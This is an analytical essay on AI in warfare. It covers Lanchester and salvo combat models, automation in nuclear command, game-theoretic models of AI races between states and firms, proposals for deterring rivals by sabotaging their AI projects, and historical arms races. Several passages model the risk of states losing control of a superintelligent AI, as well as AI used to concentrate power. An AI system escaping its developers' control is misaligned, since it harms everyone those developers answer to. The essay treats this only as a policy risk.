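According to ScienceBlog, the superior fighters can kill nine aircraft for every one they lose. At that rate throughout the battle, they would destroy all 950 drones and lose only about 106 fighters. In Lanchester's equations, however, the 9-to-1 ratio applies only when the two sides are equal in number. With 950 drones shooting at 300 fighters, the fighters at first kill fewer than three drones for each fighter lost, and the ratio worsens from there. This result depends on all the drones being able to fight at once.

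### Where the law fails

Terrain can prevent this. In MacKay's example, tanks hidden at the edge of a wood can aim at the enemy, while the enemy has to fire blindly into the trees. When fire is unaimed, strength depends on quality times numbers, without the square. The 200 drones in the worked example would then only tie with the 100 crewed units. MacKay shows that a similar linear law can apply even to aimed fire when a few excellent units face a much larger force, because the larger force can't use all its units at once. In RAND's example, a linear law would require 2,700 drones to match the 300 fighters. If a fighter cost 4.7 times as much as a drone, the drones would cost nearly twice as much in total as the fighters.

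Supply limits can divide a force in the same way. If the drone side can launch only 100 of its 200 drones at a time, the crewed side defeats the first wave with about 71 units left and fights the second to a draw. Splitting a force into *N* equal waves divides its strength by *N*. A faster targeting system doesn't help a force that has run out of munitions. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* argues that software that finds more targets will push states to build larger stockpiles.

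The square law fits real battles poorly. MacKay reports weak fits for Kursk and the Ardennes, two large Second World War battles with detailed data. Other researchers have replaced the square with an exponent estimated from battle records. One analysis of a range of battles implies an exponent of about 0.7, which would raise the break-even point to 2.7 drones per operator. But the estimates vary so much between battles that MacKay considers such models of little use for predicting any particular battle. The worked example therefore supports the general claim that numbers can make up for quality more strongly than it supports the specific figure of 1.41 drones per operator.

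Davis makes a more basic objection. Lanchester's equations describe a steady stream of fire, while attack drones arrive in salvos, as missiles do, and a defender can shoot them down. The salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, an American naval researcher, put losses at

ships lost = (incoming drones − interceptions) / hits needed to sink a ship

Suppose ten ships can each stop three drones, and two hits sink a ship. The fleet can stop 30 drones, so if 50 attack, 20 get through and sink all ten ships. Massing ships gives the enemy a reason to send one overwhelming salvo, so Hughes favoured dispersing them. He also favoured firing effectively before the enemy does. Davis concludes that armies need to spread out while enemy drones can reach them and concentrate only briefly to take an objective.

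The same technology may also improve countermeasures. The Dupuy Institute's *Quantity Has A Quality All Its Own* (2018) recounts a dispute between two analysts, Shmuel Shmuel and Paul Scharre. Shmuel argued that the computing that guides robotic vehicles could also aim old-fashioned anti-aircraft guns, making them a cheap defence against swarms. Lanchester's assumption that each unit attacks one enemy at a time does not hold for a gun that can destroy several drones with one burst.

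More detailed simulations can introduce errors of their own. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) simulates drones defending a valuable target against a swarm whose members steer away from the defenders. In one version of the model, the attackers keep steering away from defenders they have effectively destroyed, an error that Walton and colleagues call "ghost herding". Correcting it can substantially change both the target's predicted survival and the number of defenders it seems to need. A navy that relied on the uncorrected model could therefore buy the wrong number of drones.

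### Fragile, identical and easy to copy

These models all treat quality as a fixed number, but a machine's quality can fall sharply in conditions unlike those it trained on. A classifier that learned to recognise tanks in summer may miss them under snow. An enemy can also create such conditions on purpose. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021) describes AI as better and faster than people at finding objects in clutter, but easy to fool. In the worked example, if decoys draw half of the drones' shots, the drones' quality falls to 0.25 and 200 of them can only tie.

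The RAND researchers expect AI to improve deception as well as detection, according to ScienceBlog. Software could coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. More computing power won't necessarily overcome this deception, because even a very intelligent system can't analyse information it doesn't have.

Identical machines also tend to make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose each of the 200 drones has a 10 percent chance of being fooled by a new kind of camouflage. If their errors are independent, about 20 drones fail and the other 180 still win comfortably. If all the drones run the same software and respond to the camouflage in the same way, there is a 10 percent chance that all 200 fail at once, even though the average number of failures is still 20. Human crews make many errors too, but they are less likely to all make the same one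 at the same time.

Even a system that works may not give its owner an advantage for long. The American think tank CNAS (2024) found that commercial drone technology spread so quickly between Russia and Ukraine that neither side gained a decisive edge. Ferguson agrees that the components are easy to obtain, but he still expects AI to favour large powers. The square law offers some support for this view, because it implies that a country with three times as many equally good drones has nine times the strength. Copying may therefore make manufacturing capacity matter more than software.

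### How speed can take time from political leaders

If the first effective salvo can decide a battle, leaders may have very little time to prevent one. *When Speed Kills* (Horowitz, 2019) considers how the speed of autonomous weapons and weaker human control over them could affect arms races and crises. Fighting at machine speed may bring a quicker victory, but Horowitz warns that it may also bring a quicker defeat, according to *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Leaders who fear losing before they can confer may adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons when sensors report an attack but before anything has landed, or pre-delegation, which gives lower commanders advance authority to fire. Either policy leaves less opportunity to discover that a warning was false.

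Horowitz's 2026 article also gives the case against this fear. Suppose a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, confirming the warning takes eight, and sending orders takes four. The leader then has eight minutes to decide. Software that confirms the warning in two minutes raises this to 14. But if the rival builds missiles that arrive in 12 minutes, the leader has only six minutes with the software, fewer than the original eight, and none without it.

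Horowitz adds that armed forces want weapons that work and are reluctant to give up control of them, and that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden defeat in conventional fighting. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* is more pessimistic, arguing that AI accelerates a trend towards fast and complex warfare that weakens human control and makes escalation more likely. It relies on fictional scenarios, which can show how a crisis might escalate but not how often this would happen. Horowitz acknowledges that his side of the debate has no direct evidence either. He suggests that the danger changes over time, because people may trust a new system too much at first, then too little after its early failures, and only later judge it accurately.

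A state may let machines make decisions even if it would rather leave them to humans. For example, two navies might each be able to cripple the other with one salvo, and deciding to fire might take 20 seconds with human approval and two without it. If both keep approval, neither has an advantage, and both have a chance to notice that a radar contact is an airliner. If only one drops approval, it can fire 18 seconds sooner. If both drop it, they are equal again but have lost the human check. Each may therefore prefer that both keep approval. But neither can see the other's software, so a navy that merely expects its rival to drop approval has a reason to drop its own.

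This pressure depends on how much a side loses by firing second. If the ships can disperse, absorb a salvo and still fire back, 18 seconds matter much less. A navy can also keep human approval for ordinary contacts and let machines take over only during a mass attack.

### Air defence, ground campaigns and nuclear command

The argument that autonomy is needed for speed is strongest in air defence. The defender has seconds to respond to an incoming missile, and waiting for approval may mean not firing at all. Many of the targets are uncrewed, so a correct interception may kill nobody. But the system can misidentify a friendly aircraft. Horowitz cites the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 as an example of automation bias.

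Decision speed matters less in a ground campaign because people and supplies still have to move. If a brigade needs six hours to plan an attack and 48 to move and resupply, instant planning would shorten the operation by only 11 percent. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre contrasts physical war, which logistics slow down, with cyberwar, which already runs at machine speed. Individual fights on the ground can still be quick. Davis calculates that an operator flying one drone at a time could attack an approaching tank six times before the tank was close enough to fire back. But that advantage comes from the drone's range and low cost, and a person can control every flight.

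In nuclear command, the value of speed depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state whose missile submarines will survive an attack can wait and check a warning before responding. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a computer's report of an American attack to be a malfunction. An AI system for this task would have to learn mostly from simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real ones. For a state with secure forces, the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake far outweighs the benefit of saving a few minutes.

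A state that doubts its forces would survive an attack has more reason to automate. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may find this more tempting than the United States does. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. An article in War on the Rocks sets out the rationalist case for automatic retaliation, which is that deterrence may be stronger if the enemy knows in advance what will trigger it. That benefit depends on the system never mistaking something else for an attack.

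AI could make more states feel insecure by helping their enemies to track mobile missile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts that tracking alone would be enough, because an attacker has to destroy the launchers before they move, and nearly all at once. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of destroying them all would be about 8 percent. But a government may respond to what it fears an enemy can do, even if the enemy can't do it. A fast conventional war could also threaten nuclear forces by accident. Some countries run their conventional and nuclear forces through the same command and communication systems, so a strike meant to slow an army could also cut a leader's link to the nuclear arsenal.

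## Game theory of races between rival states

The two navies in the last section would both prefer to keep human approval, but each has a reason to drop its own. Game theory studies choices like this, in which one side's best move depends on what the other side does. A race can result from what both governments want, or only from mistrust. Whether the competition over AI is the first or second kind depends largely on how likely and how harmful governments think a disaster would be, and those estimates can't be derived from a model.

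### One game with three outcomes

Suppose two states each decide whether to race for very capable AI or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 1. If both race, each gets 2. Racing can also cause a disaster, such as a loss of control over the AI, that reduces each state's payoff by *L*. The probability of a disaster is 10 percent if one state races and 15 percent if both do. The expected payoffs are then 4 − 0.10*L* for racing alone, 1 − 0.10*L* for holding back alone, and 2 − 0.15*L* for each state if both race.

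| Cost of disaster | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| *L* = 15 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| *L* = 25 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.75 |

When *L* is 5, racing gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does. It gets 3.5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1.25 instead of 0.5 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1.25, although both could have had 3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When *L* is 15, holding back is better if the rival holds back, but racing is still better if the rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma, because each state holds back only if it trusts the other to do the same. When *L* is 25, holding back is better whatever the rival does, so neither state needs to trust the other.

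The game changes at *L* = 10 and again at *L* = 20. Between these values, a state needs less trust in its rival as *L* rises. At *L* = 12, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that its rival will too. At *L* = 15, a chance of more than one in three is enough.

This middle range exists because the second racer adds less danger than the first, 5 percentage points instead of 10. If it also added 10, the middle range would vanish. If it added none, a state that expected its rival to race would always race too, because holding back would not reduce the danger. People who say there is no point in stopping because China will build the technology anyway are implicitly assuming that the second racer adds little or no danger.

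The two governments may also disagree about *L*. If one believes it is 5 and the other believes it is 15, the first will race. If the second knows this, it will race too, even though it would have kept to a mutual pause. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as a possible "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. It also warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seems unacceptable. If being left behind is worth −1 instead of 1 in the worked game, holding back against a racing rival is the better choice only when *L* is above 60, but holding back against a restrained rival is still better from 10. Fear of losing therefore greatly widens the range of *L* in which a government's best choice depends on whether it trusts its rival to hold back, but it does not increase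 the temptation to race against a rival that holds back.

### Trading safety for speed

States can also race more or less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each of *n* teams chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* measures hostility, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

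Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the cut gains it ε*se*/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

*s* = μ / *en*

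or at full safety if this is above 1. More racers and more hostility both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive the risk when each team knows only its own capability and when each team knows every team's capability. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2.

| Racers and hostility | No one knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
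|---|---|---|---|
| 2 racers, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 racers, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 racers, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 racers, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the danger here because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a fully hostile runner-up therefore runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

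The pattern has exceptions. When hostility and μ are both low, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. More racers can also reduce the risk slightly if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because at least one is likely to be strong enough to win without skimping on safety.

The model's main limitation when applied to governments is that it assumes a team loses in a disaster only what it would have gained by winning. It therefore doesn't describe a state that fears extinction far more than it values victory.

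### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit. Two states compete for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant work. Each either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses until it can develop the technology safely. A safe win is worth 1, and the other state then gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If the superintelligence is uncontrolled, both states lose *C*, which can be greater than 1. The model also includes the leader's head start, Δ, and technological uncertainty, σ. The higher σ is, the less a head start or a sprint determines who wins.

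If the two states are level, pausing is better against a paused rival when

*C* > (*W* / 0.30)(1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) − 1

and better against a racing rival when

*C* > (0.85*W* / 0.30)(exp(0.15/σ) − 1) − 1

With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6 both states race, between the thresholds they need trust to pause, and above 8.9 both pause. These outcomes match the worked game at *L* = 5, 15 and 25. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less attractive when it may not decide anything.

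A clear lead produces a fourth outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". With a head start of 0.2 and the other values as before, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice, so it has little to gain from cutting corners. The follower has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners. If *C* is between roughly 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races. A country that slows down because it feels safely ahead may therefore give its rival a chance to win.

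A threshold of 1.6 is low, since most governments would presumably consider extinction more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If they race anyway, they probably put the risk well below 15 percent or expect their rival to race. Roussel and colleagues took the 15 percent from surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. But such surveys measure opinion on the overall danger of advanced AI, while the risk in the model is the danger that racing adds compared with pausing.

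The pause in this model may also be more attractive than a real one, because it removes all the risk and one of the two states still wins afterwards. The model therefore supports slow, safe development more clearly than it supports a permanent ban. A government has less reason to accept a pause if it expects the pause to last forever or doubts that it would make the technology safe.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, which would make a pause more likely. They cite open letters from researchers, a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year. This is decent evidence that researchers and voters have become more worried, but weaker evidence about what governments would give up. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition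 still dominates.

### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue for restraint without estimating how bad a disaster would be. They start from two beliefs behind calls for an American race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that anyone who holds both beliefs should fear the race, but they don't defend the beliefs themselves.

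If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before it was complete. The racing state could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to keep the project secret, but a project this large would be hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Rivals might also hold off if they thought they could win, but that would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety. Successful espionage would erase the lead, but preventing it would give rivals more reason to attack.

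A state that gets past this danger still has to control the AI it builds. The AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to stay ahead of every rival's response, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it. AI that can defeat any foreign army can also defeat the state's own army, so the few people in charge of it could take over the government. An American victory might therefore end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

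Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state's payoff is 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint best whatever the rival does, but their text matches the version here.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Inspections could then miss many violations and still be useful. The threshold is so low because the payoff for mutual restraint is so high, and that payoff is only illustrative.

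They also give an example in which racing is rational. A state thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks that if it abstains, there is a 20 percent chance that its rival will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it should go ahead. An agreement that reduced the rival's chance to below 10 percent would reverse the decision, even if the state cared only about its own survival.

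The argument applies only to people who hold both beliefs. Kahl and Mitre, for instance, doubted that being first would be decisive. A government that wants a gradual lead in productivity or drones can race for one without threatening anyone's nuclear deterrent. A government may also believe that it can control its own AI but that its rival can't.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race. This matters a lot in a trust dilemma, though not in a prisoner's dilemma, where the opponent races anyway. In a trust dilemma, each state holds back only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same, so a government preparing for a race may cause one by announcing that it intends to win.

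### Rivals that watch and respond

In the models so far, each side chooses once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (an all-out race), and suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g* below 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only while the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, and becomes more likely as the gap grows. "Pacing" means developing AI no faster than safety allows. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does.

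The outcome depends on how the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster, compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profits that both firms get if both race instead of pacing. If the danger is below it, pacing can't last. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the danger is above it, an all-out race isn't stable. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are stable, as in a stag hunt. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to support restraint.

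The cutoffs also suggest that commercial and military races differ. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms profit when both advance. Military strength is more relative, because two armies that improve equally gain little against each other. As β approaches α, the lower cutoff approaches zero while the upper one stays the same. Military rivals could therefore sustain restraint even if the danger is slight, but they could also get stuck in a race that benefits neither.

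Restraint is difficult for the leader in this model because it has to wait while the follower races to catch up. Few governments would want to tell voters that they are letting a rival do so. If safety research is too far behind, the leader loses too much by waiting and races forever.

Pacing also depends on how quickly each side can see what the other is doing. A firm that races unseen builds up a lead of (1 − *g*) times the delay before its rival notices. At *g* = 0.5, a six-month delay gives it the equivalent of three months of all-out work. When the danger is moderate, a long enough delay makes cheating worthwhile, and pacing breaks down.

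By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because their teams choose only once, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to punish cheating. Governments that monitor each other for years are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, but in a final sprint that ends before anyone can respond, transparency may well do harm.

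Repetition can support restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. If the states play the worked game at *L* = 5 every year, and one year of cheating leads to mutual racing from then on, the cheater gains 0.5 in the first year and loses 1.75 in every later year. A state should therefore hold back if it values next year's payoff at more than about 22 percent of this year's. But if one year of racing can produce a permanent lead, as in some of Sytsma's simulations, the cheater may never suffer those later losses.

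People seem to respond to rivals roughly this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's earlier actions, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This fits Subversion quite well, though such an experiment can't reproduce a government's stakes or advisers.

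### Deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman treat the risk of a pre-emptive attack as a reason not to race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the same risk to keep the peace. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack because the victim could still retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect them to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Rivals have a motive for sabotage because the state could dominate them if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI itself could endanger them if the state loses control.

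A state could sabotage a rival's AI project by means ranging from hacking that quietly spoils a training run to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the situation between AI powers. To make this situation more stable, they suggest that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

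In the worked game at *L* = 5, a state that races alone expects 3.5 and its restrained rival expects 0.5. Suppose that sabotage by the rival would stop the project and leave both with 1. The rival prefers 1 to 0.5, so its threat is believable. The would-be racer gets 3 if it holds back, 3.5 if it races without being stopped, and 1 if it is stopped, so it should hold back if the chance of being stopped is above 20 percent. The threat of sabotage can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which restraint is stable, even if sabotage isn't certain to work.

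The critics' objections concern the numbers in this example. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* similarly objects that nuclear analogies often assume great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival crosses it. A state could miss a rival's project, but it could also sabotage a rival that was holding back. If a quarter of restrained states are sabotaged, restraint is worth 2.5 instead of 3, and the chance of stopping a state that does race has to be above 40 percent to deter it.

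Red lines are another weakness. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since everyone knows when a nuclear attack has happened. Nuclear retaliation also comes after the attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. AI improves gradually, so a state would have to choose some point between an ordinary commercial model and a bid for dominance, and then convince its rival that it would resort to sabotage at that point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* finds the red lines unclear and hard to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could do more than delay progress.

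Sabotage could also start a war. Suppose the risk is 10 percent and war would lower each side's payoff by 10. The saboteur's expected payoff then falls from 1 to 0, below the 0.5 it gets by doing nothing, so the racer can ignore the threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China, and that past sabotage has mostly happened in wartime. It adds that this kind of deterrence requires security at AI projects to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival states to see inside and interfere.

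*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) cites Iran's drone attacks on data centres as one way to weaken an adversary's AI. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that states have the means to carry out such attacks, but it provides little evidence about whether the threat of them would make a great power stop a project it considered vital.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics that no superpower would stay passive while its rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. Capable states would threaten sabotage anyway, they argue, so the useful question is which measures could turn those threats into stable deterrence. MIRI accepts much of this premise, agreeing that states can't be expected to do nothing.

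The reply is convincing against anyone who hopes for a race without threats. It is less convincing against the objections about observation and red lines, because a state that is willing to sabotage a project must still identify the right one. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that states are inclined to sabotage rival projects, and the critics are right that those projects are hard to observe, the result could be frequent sabotage without much deterrence.

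### Politicians and companies

All these models treat each state or firm as a single player with one set of preferences, which Roussel and colleagues list among their own model's limitations. An American president faces an election every four years, so a policy with quick benefits can be chosen even if it is bad for the country in the long run. In the worked game, suppose a disaster would bring a loss of 15, but today's leaders count only half of it because it would probably happen under a later government. They then act as if *L* were 7.5 and face a prisoner's dilemma, although their country is in a stag hunt.

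Leaders may also want things that their country doesn't. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power among the dangers of a race, but those who expect to hold that power may see this as a benefit. This weakens the assumption that a government will avoid a race because racing threatens the country's political system.

Private firms do most of the racing in the United States, which further complicates the race between states. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that go from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger it adds. In the model, when the companies race, they take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the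 risk falls to 4.1 percent. If only one company slows to the common pace, the others slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost.

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs to the model. Gan took both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose that speed. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of competition makes them choose it. The comparison between policies is more useful. Forcing every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, up from 5 percent, reduces the risk only to 53.6 percent, because the companies still race. Gan expects the same weakness in the accord that six American AI and chip companies signed with the White House in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

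A government could limit how fast its companies move, but those companies also compete with foreign ones. Gan finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because nobody could then get ahead, but publication would also give those discoveries to rivals abroad. Similarly, if a government imposes a speed limit and the other country doesn't, it has chosen to hold back alone, which in the worked game gives it a payoff of at most 0.5 when *L* is 5 or more.

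## Earlier races for military and technological superiority

Game theory can explain why rivals race, but history offers some evidence on what it can't establish, which is how often races end in war and whether the winner gains much. Arms races have often come before wars, though it is hard to tell whether the weapons or the existing hostility caused the wars. Technological leads have mattered most when the leading country used the technology widely or when its enemy had no time to catch up.

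### Whether arms races lead to war

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, it multiplied the rates at which the two sides' military spending had been rising beforehand, which gives a high score only if both were arming quickly. If both sides' spending grew at 10 percent, the score is 100, but if one side's grew at 19 percent and the other's at 1 percent, the score is 19. By this measure, 28 disputes followed an arms race, and 23 of those became wars, compared with only three of the other 71.

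Critics doubted that the gap was so large. Much of it came from the two world wars, because Wallace counted each pair of opponents separately, so a war between three allies and two enemies would count as six wars. In 1983 the political scientist Paul Diehl, who could not reproduce Wallace's index, counted a race only if both sides had raised spending by an average of at least 8 percent a year for three years. By his count, 3 of 13 disputes that followed a race became wars, compared with 9 of 73 other disputes, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

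Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument over whether arms races lead to war by testing Diehl's measure and another one on several sets of disputes. Races were linked to war in every set, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. In one large set, 14 of 53 disputes after a race became wars (26 percent), compared with 17 of 204 others (8 percent). Many of the races that Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that were at war with each other within five years. Even so, most disputes that followed a race in the large set did not become wars, and more than half of the wars came without a race.

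All these studies start with disputes, so they miss any case in which a build-up deterred a rival from starting one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, instead looked for races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They identified 71 races, according to the documentation for peacesciencer's *Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry*. Races made disputes and wars more likely, and the study found no sign of deterrence.

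Hostility alone could still explain why countries in arms races go to war more often. Suppose that 100 pairs of countries are hostile and 20 percent of them go to war, while 900 pairs are calm and 2 percent of them go to war, and that arming changes neither rate. If 60 of the hostile pairs and 90 of the calm ones race, about 9 percent of the racing pairs go to war, compared with 3 percent of the rest, which is roughly the ratio Sample found. Gibler and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing rivals only with other rivals and by modelling disputes and wars separately, but some rivals are more hostile than others. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious.

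*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) followed 161 countries over 75 years and found that higher military spending did not make conflict more likely in the short run. A 12 percent increase in spending was associated with a 2 percent lower likelihood of conflict ten years later, or about half a percentage point. Countries often arm because they expect a war, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is, so the lack of a short-run link is fairly strong evidence against a large increase in risk.

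But most of the conflicts in these data are civil wars, and Benmelech and Monteiro find no clear effect on wars between states. When they look at pairs of countries, joint spending reduces conflict only if they also count indirect conflict, such as support for the other country's enemies. They also measure ordinary changes in spending, most of which are not races. Their results therefore don't contradict Gibler and colleagues as much as they seem to. Higher spending was also associated with more deaths in battle, so a build-up may make wars deadlier without making them much less common.

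Failing to arm can be dangerous too. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* blames the Second World War on the failure of France, Britain and the United States to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan, not on the arms race itself. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser argues that a state should arm, even at some risk of war, if a build-up is the best way to protect itself in its particular situation. Otherwise, it pays for weapons that leave it less safe. To judge this, a government has to know its rival's capabilities and intentions, and governments have been badly wrong about both.

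### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted two capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones, enough to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power. Britain had a large lead in battleships, but in 1906 it commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much faster and better armed that it made older battleships obsolete. According to Weapons and Warfare, the British had "negated their own considerable advantage" in the older types.

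If one navy has 40 ships and its rival has 20, a new type of warship that makes all 60 nearly worthless erases the leader's 20-ship advantage, and both must start again almost from zero. Britain probably couldn't have prevented this by delaying its own new ship, since the United States and Japan were already planning similar ones. Germany took the opportunity and was starting four large ships a year by 1908.

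Britain won anyway because it still had more money and shipyards. Raising taxes to pay for the ships caused a constitutional crisis in Britain, but Germany's political system made new taxes much harder to pass. By the outbreak of war, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers built or under construction and Germany had 26, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). A new weapon can therefore wipe out a lead in existing weapons without changing which country is best placed to build the next ones. If cheap drones make crewed aircraft obsolete, the United States could lose much of the value of its air force, and the outcome of the race would then depend on manufacturing, where China is strong.

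Statistics count the Anglo-German naval race as one that ended in war, but the connection was indirect, and the race did not cause the decision for war in 1914. Clear-headed observers on both sides saw early on that Germany had lost. The race left mutual distrust, and losing it fed a panic among German leaders about their country's place in the world, which made them readier to take risks in July 1914. Attempts at arms control failed because each side wanted terms that favoured it. Tirpitz could block any deal, and Britain mainly wanted to keep its superiority at a lower cost.

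### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal history for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), compares the official projections of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agreed projection | Air Force projection |
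|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
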